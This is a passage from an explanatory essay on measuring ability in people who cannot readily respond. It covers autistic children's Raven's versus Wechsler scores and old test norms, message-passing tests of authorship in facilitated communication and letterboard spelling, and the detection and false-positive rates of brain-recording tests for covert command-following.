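Supporters of Raven's reply that it tests more than an isolated visual talent, because its harder items require the child to work out several rules and combine them. Psychologists had often assumed that autistic people were weak at this. Soulières and colleagues report that the difficulty of individual items for autistic and non-autistic children was closely matched, with a correlation of 0.96. This makes it less likely that autistic children were bypassing the reasoning with a trick. They also describe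 a brain-imaging study of autistic and non-autistic people with similar Wechsler IQs. The autistic participants solved the Raven's puzzles 23% to 42% faster, depending on difficulty, but no more accurately. Their speed suggests a real strength, but their equal accuracy is harder to reconcile with a large gap between the tests, since they should then have solved more puzzles than non-autistic people with similar Wechsler IQs.

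Most of the studies supporting a large gap come from the same research group in Montreal. Other teams have also found higher Raven's scores, including in a large sample drawn from the general population of autistic children. So the gap is fairly well established, but it is less clear that the higher score is more accurate. Bölte and colleagues proposed following people over time to see which test better predicts how they function later. This would help more than comparing averages again, although how people function also depends on the education and support they receive.

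Guerrera and colleagues' recent results with minimally verbal children were less hopeful than those of Courchesne and colleagues. They reviewed the records of 189 such children, all tested with the Leiter-3, an intelligence test that requires no language. The children's average IQ was 60, compared with 88 among 184 autistic children who could speak. Of the minimally verbal children, 26.5% scored 70 or above, so most were below the average range even on a test that didn't require them to speak.

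The choice of test may explain part of the difference from the Montreal results. Seven of Courchesne and colleagues' children had taken an earlier edition of the Leiter within the previous year. Their median score was at the 2nd percentile on the Leiter and the 19th on Raven's, though the two tests ranked the children in much the same order. Good (2026), in a commentary on Guerrera and colleagues' study, argues that even tests without speech can favour children who respond quickly, comply with requests and control their movements well. Guerrera and colleagues did not measure movement, so its effect on the children's scores is unknown. Good presents no new data, and Guerrera and colleagues largely accept the point about speech, since they too conclude that a child can have little speech and intact intelligence.

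Autistic groups sometimes score below other groups on Raven's too. In *Bilingualism Enhances Metalinguistic Awareness in Autism* (2025), the autistic participants had a lower average than the non-autistic participants on Raven's 2, a newer edition. A group can score higher on Raven's than on the Wechsler scales and still score below other groups on both.

### How old norms raise scores

Two tests can also give different results because their publishers collected the norms in different years. Average performance on intelligence tests rose for much of the past century, a trend called the Flynn effect. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that the rise in the United States was about 3 IQ points per decade. A publisher sets the average at 100 for the people who took the test when it was new. If later generations answer more questions correctly,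 their average member will score above 100 on the old norms.

Suppose a child's IQ is 68 relative to other children of the same age today, but the school uses a test with norms that are 20 years old. At 3 points per decade, the old norms add 6 points, so the child scores 74. Two years later the school buys a new edition with fresh norms, and the child scores 68. The child has kept pace with other children, but the records show a loss of 6 points and a fall below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability.

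*Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* examined school records from nine American districts and found that children's IQs fell substantially when the second test had newer norms. Children who took the same edition both times gained very slightly. The drop therefore probably came from the new norms, not from a decline in the children or a failure of their special education.

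To correct for old norms, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities recommends subtracting 0.3 points from an IQ score for every year since the publisher collected the norms. The correction matters a great deal in American death penalty cases, because the Supreme Court has barred the execution of people with intellectual disability. It may now be too large for adults. Winter and colleagues analysed results from 186 people aged 16 to 90 who took both the old and new adult Wechsler tests, and found that scores rose by only 1.2 points per decade, compared with the 3 points the correction assumes. They caution that their figure does not apply to children under 16. A single correction also does not suit every kind of item. In *To g or Not to g?*, which covers 1,187 children tested between 1957 and 1999, the rise differed substantially between subtests.

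Old norms cannot explain much of the gap that Nader and colleagues found. Their Raven's norms dated from 1998 and the WISC-IV from 2003. At the traditional rate of 3 IQ points per decade, those five years would account for only about 1.5 points of the autistic children's gap, which was equivalent to about 16. The non-autistic children were scored on the same norms and showed no gap.

In Courchesne and colleagues' study, however, the norms may have mattered more. The 27 non-autistic children in the comparison group had an average IQ of 97 on the WISC-IV, but their Raven's scores corresponded to about 105. The examiners varied the order of the tests, so practice is an unlikely explanation, but older or more lenient Raven's norms could explain the difference. If the norms also raised the autistic children's scores by 8 points, correcting for this would lower that group's average from about 83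 to 75, and some of the 17 children at or above the 5th percentile would probably drop below it. But the norms did not affect how many children could take the test. Of the 30 autistic children, none completed the WISC-IV and 26 obtained a score on Raven's.

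## Facilitated communication: who is answering?

The autistic children in Montreal placed their puzzle pieces without help. Other nonspeaking autistic people answer questions by spelling while a parent, teacher or therapist supports their arm or holds up an alphabet board. A correct answer may come from the person spelling or from the helper, and the score is the same either way.

Psychologists in Berlin met this problem in 1904 with a horse called Clever Hans, who seemed to read numbers and do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reports that when the horse had to read a number from a card, 98% of his answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did. For addition, the horse's owner whispered one number to Hans and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31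 when the questioner knew the sum.

Pfungst eventually found the signal. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads a little without meaning to, and he stopped. In a sample of trials Pfungst printed, every wrong answer was too high, such as 14 taps for an 8, as one would expect if Hans had seen no signal to stop.

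### What the helper does

In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator usually supports the person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder while the person points to letters or pictures. Americans began using it in the early 1990s. Two later methods don't use physical support. Soma Mukhopadhyay developed the Rapid Prompting Method for her autistic son and brought it to the United States in 2001. In her method, the helper holds up a letterboard and encourages the speller with words and gestures. Elizabeth Vosseller, a speech pathologist in Virginia, later launched a nearly identical method called Spelling to Communicate, according to PhillyVoice's *MAHA's treatments for autism* (2026).

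These methods are fairly common. WSJ Free Expression's *Is the Rapid Prompting Method a Miracle or Mirage?* cites a 2018 study in which 17% of 535 special education teachers in Tennessee used the Rapid Prompting Method every day.

Supporters say that trouble planning and carrying out movements keeps many autistic people from expressing much of the language they know. The helper is supposed to steady the body, hold the person's attention and calm their nerves. The idea is plausible, since many autistic people do have trouble with motor coordination, and it resembles the case for letting people with cerebral palsy answer without pointing. But a helper who holds the arm or the board takes part in choosing every letter, whereas an assessor's gaze can give away which of four pictures is correct.

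### The message-passing test

A message-passing test works like Pfungst's trials with the horse. The tester puts up a screen so that the helper cannot see what the client sees, shows the client a picture of an object, such as a key, and asks the client to type the object's name with the helper's usual support. Someone else then compares the typed word with the picture. The tester repeats this with many pictures and varies what the helper sees.

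| Client sees | Helper sees | Expected answer if the client is the author | Expected answer if the helper is the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Nothing | Key | A guess |
| Key | Key | Key | Key |
| Key | Cup | Key | Cup |

Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz published one of the first American tests of this kind in 1993. Staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, had taken up facilitated communication two years earlier. Nine of them, all firm believers in the method, helped 12 autistic clients type. With help, every client could type at least single words, and nine reportedly typed whole sentences or held long conversations. The researchers expected to find at least some proof that the messages were genuine, according to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a critics' website.

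The researchers also tried to make the test easy. The pictures showed familiar objects, the clients got used to the room beforehand, and the helpers could encourage them and give them breaks. The clients agreed to take part by typing with their helpers. Because that typing was the method being tested, the researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a consent committee.

In *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi report that judges unfamiliar with the method scored the answers and found no clearly correct response to the client's picture in 180 trials. That total presumably leaves out the trials in which client and helper saw the same picture, because pairs did name pictures correctly in those. When the two saw different pictures, no pair typed the name of the client's picture. The only pictures they named correctly were the ones the helper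 had seen. The remaining answers were unintelligible or were real words that matched neither picture.

The helpers had not realised how much they were steering the typing, and the results devastated them. So a helper's honest belief that a client wrote the messages is poor evidence that the client did.

### Anxiety and trouble finding words

Defenders of assisted spelling say that nonspeaking people may fail message-passing tests for reasons other than the helper controlling the answers. The test may make them anxious, or they may know what a key is but be unable to retrieve the word under pressure. Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020), in *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, add that speaking children get years of practice telling adults things the adults don't know, while nonspeaking children get much less, and that even their spelling lessons with a helper mostly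 cover material the helper knows.

These are reasonable explanations for a blank or a wrong answer, but they explain less well why pairs succeeded when both people saw the same picture. In those trials the client had to find the same sort of word, in the same room and in front of the same researchers. A defender of the method could still argue that a helper who knows the answer gives better support, for example by steadying the hand at the right moment.

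This reply cannot explain why the pair types "cup" when the client sees a key and the helper sees a cup. Anxiety may stop someone from typing "key", and trouble finding words may lead to "lock" or no answer, but neither would let the client know what is on the helper's side of the screen. That information must have come from the helper.

A rough calculation shows how much stronger this evidence is than a string of errors. Suppose a test uses 20 pictures, and the client and helper see different pictures in ten trials. An anxious client who types a wrong name at random from the other 19 would match the helper's picture about once in 19 trials. Six or more matches in ten trials would happen by chance in about one in 270,000 such tests. Ten wrong answers with no matches would be unsurprising from anyone who found the task too hard.

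Researchers have also tested some of the excuses. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, summarises an experiment with three nonspeaking autistic people that tested whether the naming tasks in earlier studies had caused the failures. The result was again negative. According to the critics' list *Controlled Studies*, Saloviita and colleagues tested 11 people in familiar surroundings with staff they knew, and kept the activities close to ordinary therapy sessions. They too found that helpers influenced the messages.

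Not everyone fails the test, however. Behaviorist Book Club's *A naturalistic approach to the validation of facilitated communication* reports a 1994 study in which Simon and colleagues asked seven students with intellectual disabilities hidden questions in their normal classroom, and one student produced a message of his own. That is far below the success rate supporters of the method would expect, but it is a reason to test people individually.

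None of these results measures how much language the clients have. A client at the O.D. Heck Center may have recognised the key and known the word for it while the helper unknowingly guided their hand to C, U and P. The typed word shows only that the answer came from the helper. Clients also failed to name the pictures when they typed without physical support, but this is weak evidence that they lacked the words, because typing alone makes the physical demands that the helper was supposed to relieve. To learn what a client knows, a tester needs a response that the client can make without a helper, such as choosing a picture by eye gaze or placing a puzzle piece.

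### Letterboards and empty reviews

Experiments on facilitated communication in its original form clearly show that helpers influence the messages. A 2014 review reached that conclusion, and Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues screened 134 papers to update it in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*. They found 18 relevant papers, none of which tested authorship. Three analysed messages on the assumption that the disabled person had written them, and 15 were commentaries, all but one of them critical. The case against the method therefore still rests on the older experiments, which nobody has overturned.

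The evidence on letterboards is much thinner. A 2019 review of 108 studies that mentioned the Rapid Prompting Method found none that validly tested who was writing. Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* and again found none. Their search produced 5,856 studies that mentioned the methods, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*.

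Experiments have shown that helpers write the messages in facilitated communication, but hardly any have tested the letterboard methods. A review that finds no experiments on these methods therefore does not show that they failed a test. One research team ran a message-passing test with a minimally verbal boy or man, with his mother as the helper, and found no evidence of authentic communication. A journal was due to publish the study in 2018, but the mother withdrew her consent, saying that it compromised her identity. A single unpublished case cannot settle who writes the messages in letterboard methods.

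Schlosser and colleagues nevertheless advise people to stop using letterboard methods, or not to start, until controlled trials have shown that they work. Their main reason is that these methods closely resemble facilitated communication. *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free*, another post on the critics' website, adds that mistakes about authorship can do serious harm. The advice is a sensible rule for clinics, which have to decide before all the evidence is in, but it does not show that every letterboard user's words come from the helper.

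Professional bodies hold a similar view. At least 19 organisations had warned against facilitated communication by 2018, when the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) issued separate statements discouraging it and the Rapid Prompting Method. The harms Hemsley and colleagues cite include false allegations of sexual abuse, made in messages that the disabled person may not have written. In June 2026 the National Autism Center and the May Institute opposed all three methods. They object that the speller continues to depend on a helper, often with no plan to phase out the help. Critics also worry that families who rely on assisted spelling may miss out on better-tested aids, such as speech-generating devices that a child can operate alone.

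### Eye movements and letter tapping

The most detailed evidence in favour of letterboards comes from Vikram Jaswal's group at the University of Virginia. In their 2020 study, nine nonspeaking autistic people aged 14 to 26 wore eye-tracking glasses as they spelled. All had used a letterboard for at least two years and attended a centre whose staff considered them skilled. The same assistant read each of them a short article about the corpse flower or the Polynesian discovery of Hawaii, asked up to 24 questions, and held the board upright without touching the speller.

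Within correctly spelled words, the participants typically reached the next letter about a second after leaving the last one, and 94% of the letters they touched fitted the word they were spelling. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them, usually about half a second earlier. Like non-autistic typists, they paused longer between words than within them and were faster on common letter pairs such as "nt" than on rare ones such as "tn".

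Jaswal and colleagues argue that cueing could hardly produce such results. For each letter, the assistant would have to signal one of 26 possibilities, and the speller would have to notice the signal, interpret it and act on it, in about a second. Hans only needed to know when to start and stop. The eye movements are also evidence against the simplest form of helper control, in which the assistant slides the board under a passive finger. This evidence is stronger for some participants than for others. The share of letters they looked at before pointing to them ranged from 32% to 99%, though the tracker also worked better for some participants.

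But the assistant heard every question and had read the article aloud. Of the 24 questions, 13 or 14 asked the participant to spell a word or had a single answer based on the text. The assistant had also worked regularly with each participant for at least two years, so they could have developed habits that neither of them noticed. The rhythms of fluent spelling are also ambiguous, because the assistant was herself a fluent speller and could have passed on her own pauses.

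A cue also doesn't have to pick out one of 26 letters every time. Someone who can spell "sunflower" might need help with only the first few letters and finish the word alone. The assistant would then have chosen the answer, but the speller would still have shown knowledge of English spelling.

The study could have separated these possibilities by having someone else read the article while the assistant was out of the room. The setting, the board and the eye tracker could have stayed the same. Jaswal's group replies that message-passing tests may be unsuitable for people with little practice in telling listeners things they don't know. Yet the participants were already answering open questions, such as what they had had to wait for. If those answers were their own, the participants were telling the assistant things she did not know.

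In 2024 Jaswal, Lampi and Stockwell tested whether nonspeaking autistic people know how words are spelled. Thirty-one teenagers and adults played a game in which letters on a tablet lit up one at a time and the player tapped each one. Some sequences spelled a sentence that the researchers had just read aloud, and others were meaningless. A person who can spell should predict the next letter of the sentence and reach it sooner, as the University of Virginia's *Study Reveals Unexpected Literacy in Autistic People Who Cannot Speak* explains. About half of the participants tapped faster during the sentences.

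The tablet showed the players which letter to tap, so a helper had no message to write. This makes their speed in the game better evidence of what they themselves know than anything they spell on a board someone else holds. The evidence is still limited, because some autistic people learn to recognise printed words long before they understand them, and a person can know which letters usually follow one another without being able to compose a sentence.

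*Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, a critical reply, asks why the researchers used such an indirect measure when direct tests of reading exist. In the Jaswal Lab's *Jaswal et al. (2024)*, Jaswal responds to a related criticism by saying that researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure how much spoken language nonspeaking autistic people understand. He also says that the study does not try to show whether the Rapid Prompting Method is authentic. The Transmitter's *Some minimally verbal autistic people show signs of written language familiarity* reports that outside researchers worried people would use the study for this purpose anyway. Even if a person knows how to spell, a helper may be writing their messages.

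### The dispute in 2026

In *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing* (January 2026), Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues called for more research on assisted typing, but they did not want more message-passing studies and thought it too early for a randomised trial. Jaswal also objects that Schlosser's review excluded eye tracking, movement analysis and studies of writing style. These methods can show that a person is taking an active part in spelling, but they cannot show who chose the message unless researchers also control what the helper knows.

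The argument has moved into American politics. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, appointed two people who communicate by assisted spelling to a federal autism panel. One of them, Elizabeth Bonker, wants the government to support training in the method and considers demands for authorship tests disrespectful to disabled people. When asked why she still needed her mother to hold the keyboard after 23 years, she typed that she could manage without this help in some settings, but not in interviews with strangers. Mukhopadhyay and Vosseller have declined to submit their methods to message-passing tests, according to PhillyVoice.

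In April, Woody Brown appeared on American television to promote *Upward Bound*, a bestselling novel published under his name. His mother spoke full sentences that she said he was spelling, but the letters viewers could see did not match her words and often looked like gibberish. The broadcast raises serious doubts about whether he wrote the sentences she attributed to him that day, but viewers cannot tell from it how much of the conversation he understood.

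Both sides believe they are defending the speller. Strauss (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t You Try It?*, an essay on the website of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, argues that disbelieving people who spell is more dangerous than believing them. Elleseff (2026), in *Whose Voice Is It?*, a guide for families and professionals, says that doubting the method is meant to stop other people's words from replacing the speller's own. A message might be about where the speller wants to live or what medicine to take. If the helper wrote it, others may act on it against the speller's real wishes, but if it is genuine and nobody believes it, the speller loses their say in the decision.

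David Amaral, the journal editor who invited the January commentary, suggests testing a large group by several methods, including message passing, to find out for whom assisted spelling works. He thinks it may help a minority, especially those who go on to spell independently. Mukhopadhyay's son Tito learned to write and type by himself, according to the Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026). Once a person can write with nobody holding the board or giving prompts, there is little doubt about who writes their messages from then on. The authorship of their earlier messages remains uncertain, because a person may learn to write independently after years in which a helper did much of the writing.

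## Unresponsive patients: looking for answers in brain recordings

Some people with severe brain injuries make no deliberate movement that an examiner can see, so they cannot point to a picture, press a switch or choose an answer with their eyes. Researchers therefore ask these patients to imagine an action, such as playing tennis, and check whether their brain activity changes as it does in healthy people who follow the same instruction.

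Doctors classify these patients by their arousal and signs of awareness (Egawa, Ader and Claassen, 2024, *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*). A patient in a coma keeps their eyes closed and shows no sign of either. A patient in a vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, opens their eyes, sleeps and wakes, and may startle at a noise, but shows no awareness of themselves or their surroundings. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows slight and inconsistent, but definite, signs of awareness. Doctors call this state "minus" if the patient does no more than, say, follow the examiner with their eyes, and "plus" if the patient shows some use of language, such as obeying a command or saying a recognisable word.

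All these categories depend on behaviour. A patient who understood every word but could not move at all would look the same as one who understood nothing. The diagnosis matters because doctors and families consider the chances of recovery when they decide whether to continue life support. Egawa and colleagues cite a study of severe traumatic brain injury in which doctors had withdrawn life-sustaining treatment from 70% of the patients who died.

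### Imagining tennis

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a patient diagnosed as vegetative who seemed to follow instructions without moving. They scanned her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, the scan showed activity in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. When they asked her to imagine walking through her home, it showed activity in the parahippocampal place area and the posterior parietal cortex, according to *Brain imaging reveals covert consciousness during behavioral unresponsiveness induced by propofol*. These areas help people recognise places and find their way. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, writes that her brain activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers. Using two instructions made the result more convincing, because merely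 hearing speech would not obviously produce a different pattern for each.

Researchers now use the term cognitive motor dissociation for patients who follow no commands at the bedside but whose brain recordings show a response to commands. Many of the later tests use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG is cheaper than a scanner and can be used at the bedside. When a healthy person imagines moving a hand, certain EEG rhythms normally weaken over the part of the brain that controls that hand.

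Patients who are asked to imagine an action don't have to move, but they still have to follow the instruction and keep imagining the action on cue for several minutes. A computer program then tests whether the change in brain activity is large enough to count. A negative result may therefore mean that the patient did not understand, fell asleep or lost concentration, or that the patient did everything right and the program did not detect it. A positive result may come from imagining the action, but it can also come from chance or from something unrelated, such as tension in the scalp muscles.

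### Testing patients who can follow commands

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of these tests. It combined data from 353 adults, collected at six centres between 2006 and 2023. Each patient had an fMRI or EEG test within seven days of a standard bedside examination, the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. The bedside examiners did not know the results of the brain recordings.

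At the bedside, 241 of the patients neither followed a command nor spoke intelligibly. Sixty of them (25%) responded to commands in a brain recording. The rate was 20% among the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state and 32% among the 101 in a minimally conscious state. It also varied with the cause of the injury, from 36% after physical trauma to 9% after cardiac arrest.

The other 112 patients had followed commands or spoken intelligibly at the bedside, so most of them should have been able to understand "imagine playing tennis". But only 43 (38%) showed a response in a brain recording. Even among the 35 who had progressed beyond the minimally conscious state and could use everyday objects or answer simple questions, only 17 did.

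These 112 patients act as a positive control. The centres had already tested their methods on small groups of 5 to 16 healthy people and detected responses in 70% to 100% of them. Those tests showed the equipment and analysis could work, but healthy people do not tire after a few minutes or drift in and out of alertness. The 112 patients share more of the unresponsive group's problems, so 38% is probably a better guide to how often the tests detect a capable patient with a brain injury.

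The control is imperfect because some of the 112 may have spoken intelligibly without following a command, and some who could follow commands at the bedside may have been drowsy on the day of the scan. Bodien and colleagues also suggest that the recordings require more memory, attention and persistence than a single bedside command. A patient may be able to squeeze a hand when asked but not to imagine squeezing it repeatedly for several minutes. The centres also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives, which makes them more likely to miss genuine responses.

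Hawkins describes three patients who failed to show in an earlier fMRI study that they could follow commands. One of them later recovered enough to communicate, and said she had understood the task and tried to do it.

A negative result is therefore weak evidence that an individual patient cannot follow commands. If 40 of 100 unresponsive patients can follow commands, and the test detects 38% of those 40 and never gives a false positive, about 15 patients will test positive and 85 negative. About 25 of the 85 will be able to follow commands, so a negative result lowers a patient's chance of having this ability only from 40% to about 29%. If the test detected 90% of capable patients, a negative result would lower the chance to about 6%.

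### Two methods that rarely agree

Of the 241 patients who followed no command at the bedside, 79 had both fMRI and EEG tests, and 46% of those 79 responded on at least one. The rate was 18% among patients who had only fMRI and 13% among those who had only EEG. Bodien and colleagues conclude that using both methods detects more patients. But a second test also adds another chance of a false positive. If each method independently gave false positives in 5% of patients who could not follow commands, almost 10% of them would test positive on at least one.

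The second test is unlikely to fully explain the 46% rate. If positive results on the two methods were unrelated, rates of 18% and 13% would combine to give only about 29%. The patients who had both tests probably differed in other ways too, such as which centre they attended.

Agreement between fMRI and EEG was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.02 to 0.04. Agreement between either method and the bedside examination was slightly higher, at 0.09 to 0.15. In *Multiple tasks and neuroimaging modalities increase the likelihood of detecting covert awareness*, one patient in the minimally conscious "plus" category showed no significant response on fMRI but a clear response on EEG. Another patient, whom examiners had consistently diagnosed as vegetative, responded on both.

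The two methods can agree poorly even if neither gives false positives. If every patient in a group can follow commands and each method detects a random third of them, the methods will usually detect different people, and kappa will be about 0 even though every positive result is genuine. A patient may also be alert for one test and drowsy for the other, or the two methods may detect different abilities.

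Results also ranged from 2% of unresponsive patients at one centre to 45% at another. Some patients were recruited from intensive care soon after their injury, while families enrolled others much later. The centres also used different tasks, equipment and analyses. The study cannot show how much each of these differences contributed to the range of results.

### Are 200 trials really 200 pieces of evidence?

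In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that EEG had detected responses in three of 16 patients in a vegetative state. They asked the patients to imagine moving a hand in some blocks of trials and their toes in others. They then trained a program on part of the recording to tell "hand" from "toe" trials and tested it on the rest, where chance accuracy was 50%.

Cruse's group shared its data and software with a second group, which reached a different conclusion in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* (Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues, 2013). The second group objected that the original analysis treated every trial as independent evidence. Trials in the same block can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the task. If a patient's scalp muscles are tense during a "hand" block and relaxed during the next "toe" block, the program can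 tell the two blocks apart even if the patient is not imagining anything.

The effect on the statistics can be large. In one of the three positive patients, the program classified 61% of 202 trials correctly. If the trials were independent, guessing would do this well less than once in 1,000 attempts. But if the similarity within blocks meant that the 202 trials carried only as much information as 50 independent ones (a figure invented for illustration), guessing would do this well about 6% of the time, which is not significant by the usual 5% standard.

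Cruse's group had recognised part of the problem. They tested the program on blocks not used to train it, varied the order of the blocks, and argued that similarities within and between blocks could not explain the results. Goldfine and colleagues replied that the original analysis had still treated the trials as independent when calculating statistical significance.

Goldfine and colleagues also found direct evidence of the problem in the patients' recordings. The program had always been tested on neighbouring "hand" and "toe" blocks. When they paired blocks that were further apart, its accuracy fell to chance in one positive patient and below chance in another. The patients' EEGs also contained muscle activity that varied from block to block, while healthy volunteers' EEGs contained very little.

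Goldfine and colleagues allowed for the similarity within blocks by using a permutation test that kept each block together. The test shuffles the "hand" and "toe" labels and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a result as good as the real one. Only one of the three patients still had a significant result (p = 0.0286), and it was no longer significant after a correction for testing 16 patients. The healthy volunteers who had originally tested positive still had significant results.

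For that one patient, however, the new test could hardly have given a positive result. Eight blocks can be split into two groups of four in only 35 ways, so the lowest possible p-value was 1 in 35, or 0.0286. If only one of the 16 patients was positive, the correction would normally require a p-value of about 0.003. Goldfine and colleagues argued that the original method did not give convincing evidence that the patients had followed the commands. They did not claim that the patients had failed to follow them.

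They also compared the task periods with rest periods. The healthy volunteers showed the expected weakening of rhythms, but none of the 16 patients did. This makes it less likely that the three positive patients were imagining movements in the usual way, although an injured brain could produce a different signal.

In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) asked a man with a 12-year diagnosis of vegetative state to try to move his hands. To check for false positives, they also recorded healthy volunteers after telling them not to follow the commands. This sham control was useful because the volunteers heard the same sounds as the patient, but they could not reproduce the muscle activity and slow changes in alertness that may have affected the earlier results.

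### Running the analysis when nobody gave a command

*False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, by Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, describes a larger sham control. It appeared in November 2026, apparently as a preprint (a paper released before peer review). The researchers took EEGs from patients who had received no study commands and marked them as if somebody had given commands at set times. They then ran ten published command-following analyses on these recordings. Any positive result had to be false, because there was no command to follow.

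Seven of the ten analyses gave positive results for 0% to 6.9% of patients in a first set of ordinary hospital EEGs, and 0% to 5.2% in a second set from new patients. One of these was the method that Claassen and colleagues had used in a 2019 study of acute brain injury, with rates of 6.9% and 3.4%. The other three analyses had much higher false-call rates:

| Analysis | First set of patients | New patients | Coma after cardiac arrest |
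|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goldfine's 2011 comparison of EEG rhythms | 23.3% | 22.9% | 11.5% |
| Du Bois's 2026 test for entry to brain-computer interface training | 22.2% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
| Guger's 2018 test of attention to vibrations | 13.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

All three programs also detected genuine responses when Gorenshtein and colleagues ran them on recordings of people doing real tasks, so the high false-call rates do not mean that the programs were simply broken. Each program's high rate had a different cause.

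In the vibration test, the program makes ten predictions, each with a one in eight chance of being right by luck. A positive result requires more than 23% to be right, which means at least three of the ten. If the predictions were independent, this would happen by luck about 12% of the time. The test therefore gave about as many false positives as expected from this rule.

The result also depended on how many runs each patient received. In a group of 639 patients with seven runs each, the share with at least one positive result rose from 14.1% after the first run to 62.9% after all seven. The published rule allows two runs. Each patient's seven runs came from different parts of the same recording, so runs on different days might give different results.

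The brain-computer interface test tries many settings and moments in the recording and uses the best result. It compares the best moment of a long task period with the best moment of a short rest period, and the longer period offers more chances of a high value, even in pure noise. The test was positive for 38.4% of artificial recordings of random noise. When Gorenshtein and colleagues also required patients to pass a permutation test that du Bois's publication reports separately, the share of the first set of patients who tested positive fell from 22.2% to 2.3%. The test is meant to choose patients for training, where a false positive may do less harm than in a diagnosis.

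The 2011 comparison of rhythms had a problem similar to the one that Goldfine's group had criticised in Cruse's work. It calculated uncertainty as if several measurements from the same command were independent. Gorenshtein and colleagues changed the calculation so that each command counted as one unit. The typical variance, a measure of how much results fluctuate by chance, was 3.9 times what it would be if the measurements were independent.

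They then tested the corrected method, without further changes, on patients whose data had not been used to develop it. It gave false positives in 0.8% of those with ordinary EEGs and 2.4% of those in a coma after cardiac arrest. It also detected genuine responses in 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movements and resting, compared with 98.4% for the original version.

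The corrected method was much less successful at distinguishing imagined movements of the left hand from those of the right, giving a positive result for only 4.3% of 47 patients with acute stroke. A difference between imagining and rest may therefore show that a patient is engaged in the task, but not which movement they are imagining.

Cruse's three positive results remain in doubt despite the flaw in Goldfine's 2011 method. That method gives too many positives, yet it gave none among the 16 patients when used to compare task with rest, and the permutation test was a separate analysis. Cruse's 2011 analysis gave a positive result for about 2% of the recordings without commands, which is low but above the 0.5% its rule implies. This low rate does not settle the dispute, because Goldfine and colleagues found the problem in the three patients' own recordings.

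### When two programs follow the same instructions

Gorenshtein and colleagues rebuilt most of the analyses from published descriptions, which often left out details. When several versions fit a description, they used the one that gave the fewest positive results. They set this rule after seeing some initial results, but kept everything fixed for the new patients. Depending on the version, one to four of the ten analyses had false-call rates significantly above 5%.

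They also had two of the analyses rebuilt separately, using only the publications. On the same recordings, the rebuilt analysis for the brain-computer interface test was positive for 96.0% of patients, compared with 26.5% for the original. For the vibration test, the figures were 17.4% and 8.4%. Agreement between the two versions was poor for both tests, with kappas of 0.02 and 0.26.

The publication does not specify how to choose the test trials for the brain-computer interface test, and this omission explained most of the gap. The program learns from some trials and is then tested on others. If the test trials are picked at random, trials from the same block end up in both sets, and the program can do well by recognising the block. Setting aside whole blocks for testing prevents this. On 200 recordings without commands, random selection gave positive results in 96% of cases, and setting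 aside whole blocks gave them in 42.5%.

The rates therefore apply to these versions of the analyses, and may differ in the laboratories that developed them. They also don't show how often a patient who hears commands without following them would test positive, because the sound of a command might change the patient's EEG in ways that a recording without commands cannot reproduce. The original studies tested different patients, so their positive results may still be genuine.

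### How many unresponsive patients can follow commands?

Bodien and colleagues detected responses in 25% of unresponsive patients, but that is not the same as the share who could follow commands. The tests missed most of the patients who had shown some command-following or speech at the bedside, which suggests that the true figure is higher. False positives would make it lower. A simple formula combines the two corrections:

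true prevalence = (observed rate − false-call rate) / (detection rate − false-call rate)

The formula follows from counting the two sources of positive results. Capable patients test positive at the detection rate, and the others at the false-call rate. The observed rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by the number of patients in each group.

The table uses an observed rate of 25%, a detection rate of 38%, and three possible false-call rates. It also gives the share of positive results that would be genuine and the share of patients with negative results who could follow commands.

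| False-call rate | Patients who can follow commands | Positive results that are genuine | Patients with negative results who can follow commands |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 66% | 100% | 54% |
| 5% | 61% | 92% | 50% |
| 14% | 46% | 70% | 38% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. They assume that the tests detect capable patients equally often whether or not those patients respond at the bedside. The true detection rate could be higher or lower for patients who can follow commands but not move. They may be more alert than a typical member of the control group, or they may have a more severe injury that also disrupts the brain signal. If the detection rate were 70%, as in the least successful test of healthy people, and there were no false positives, the share who could follow commands would fall from 66% to 36%.

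The detection rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 112 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 48%. If there were no false positives, the share of capable patients would be 83% at a detection rate of 30% and 52% at a rate of 48%.

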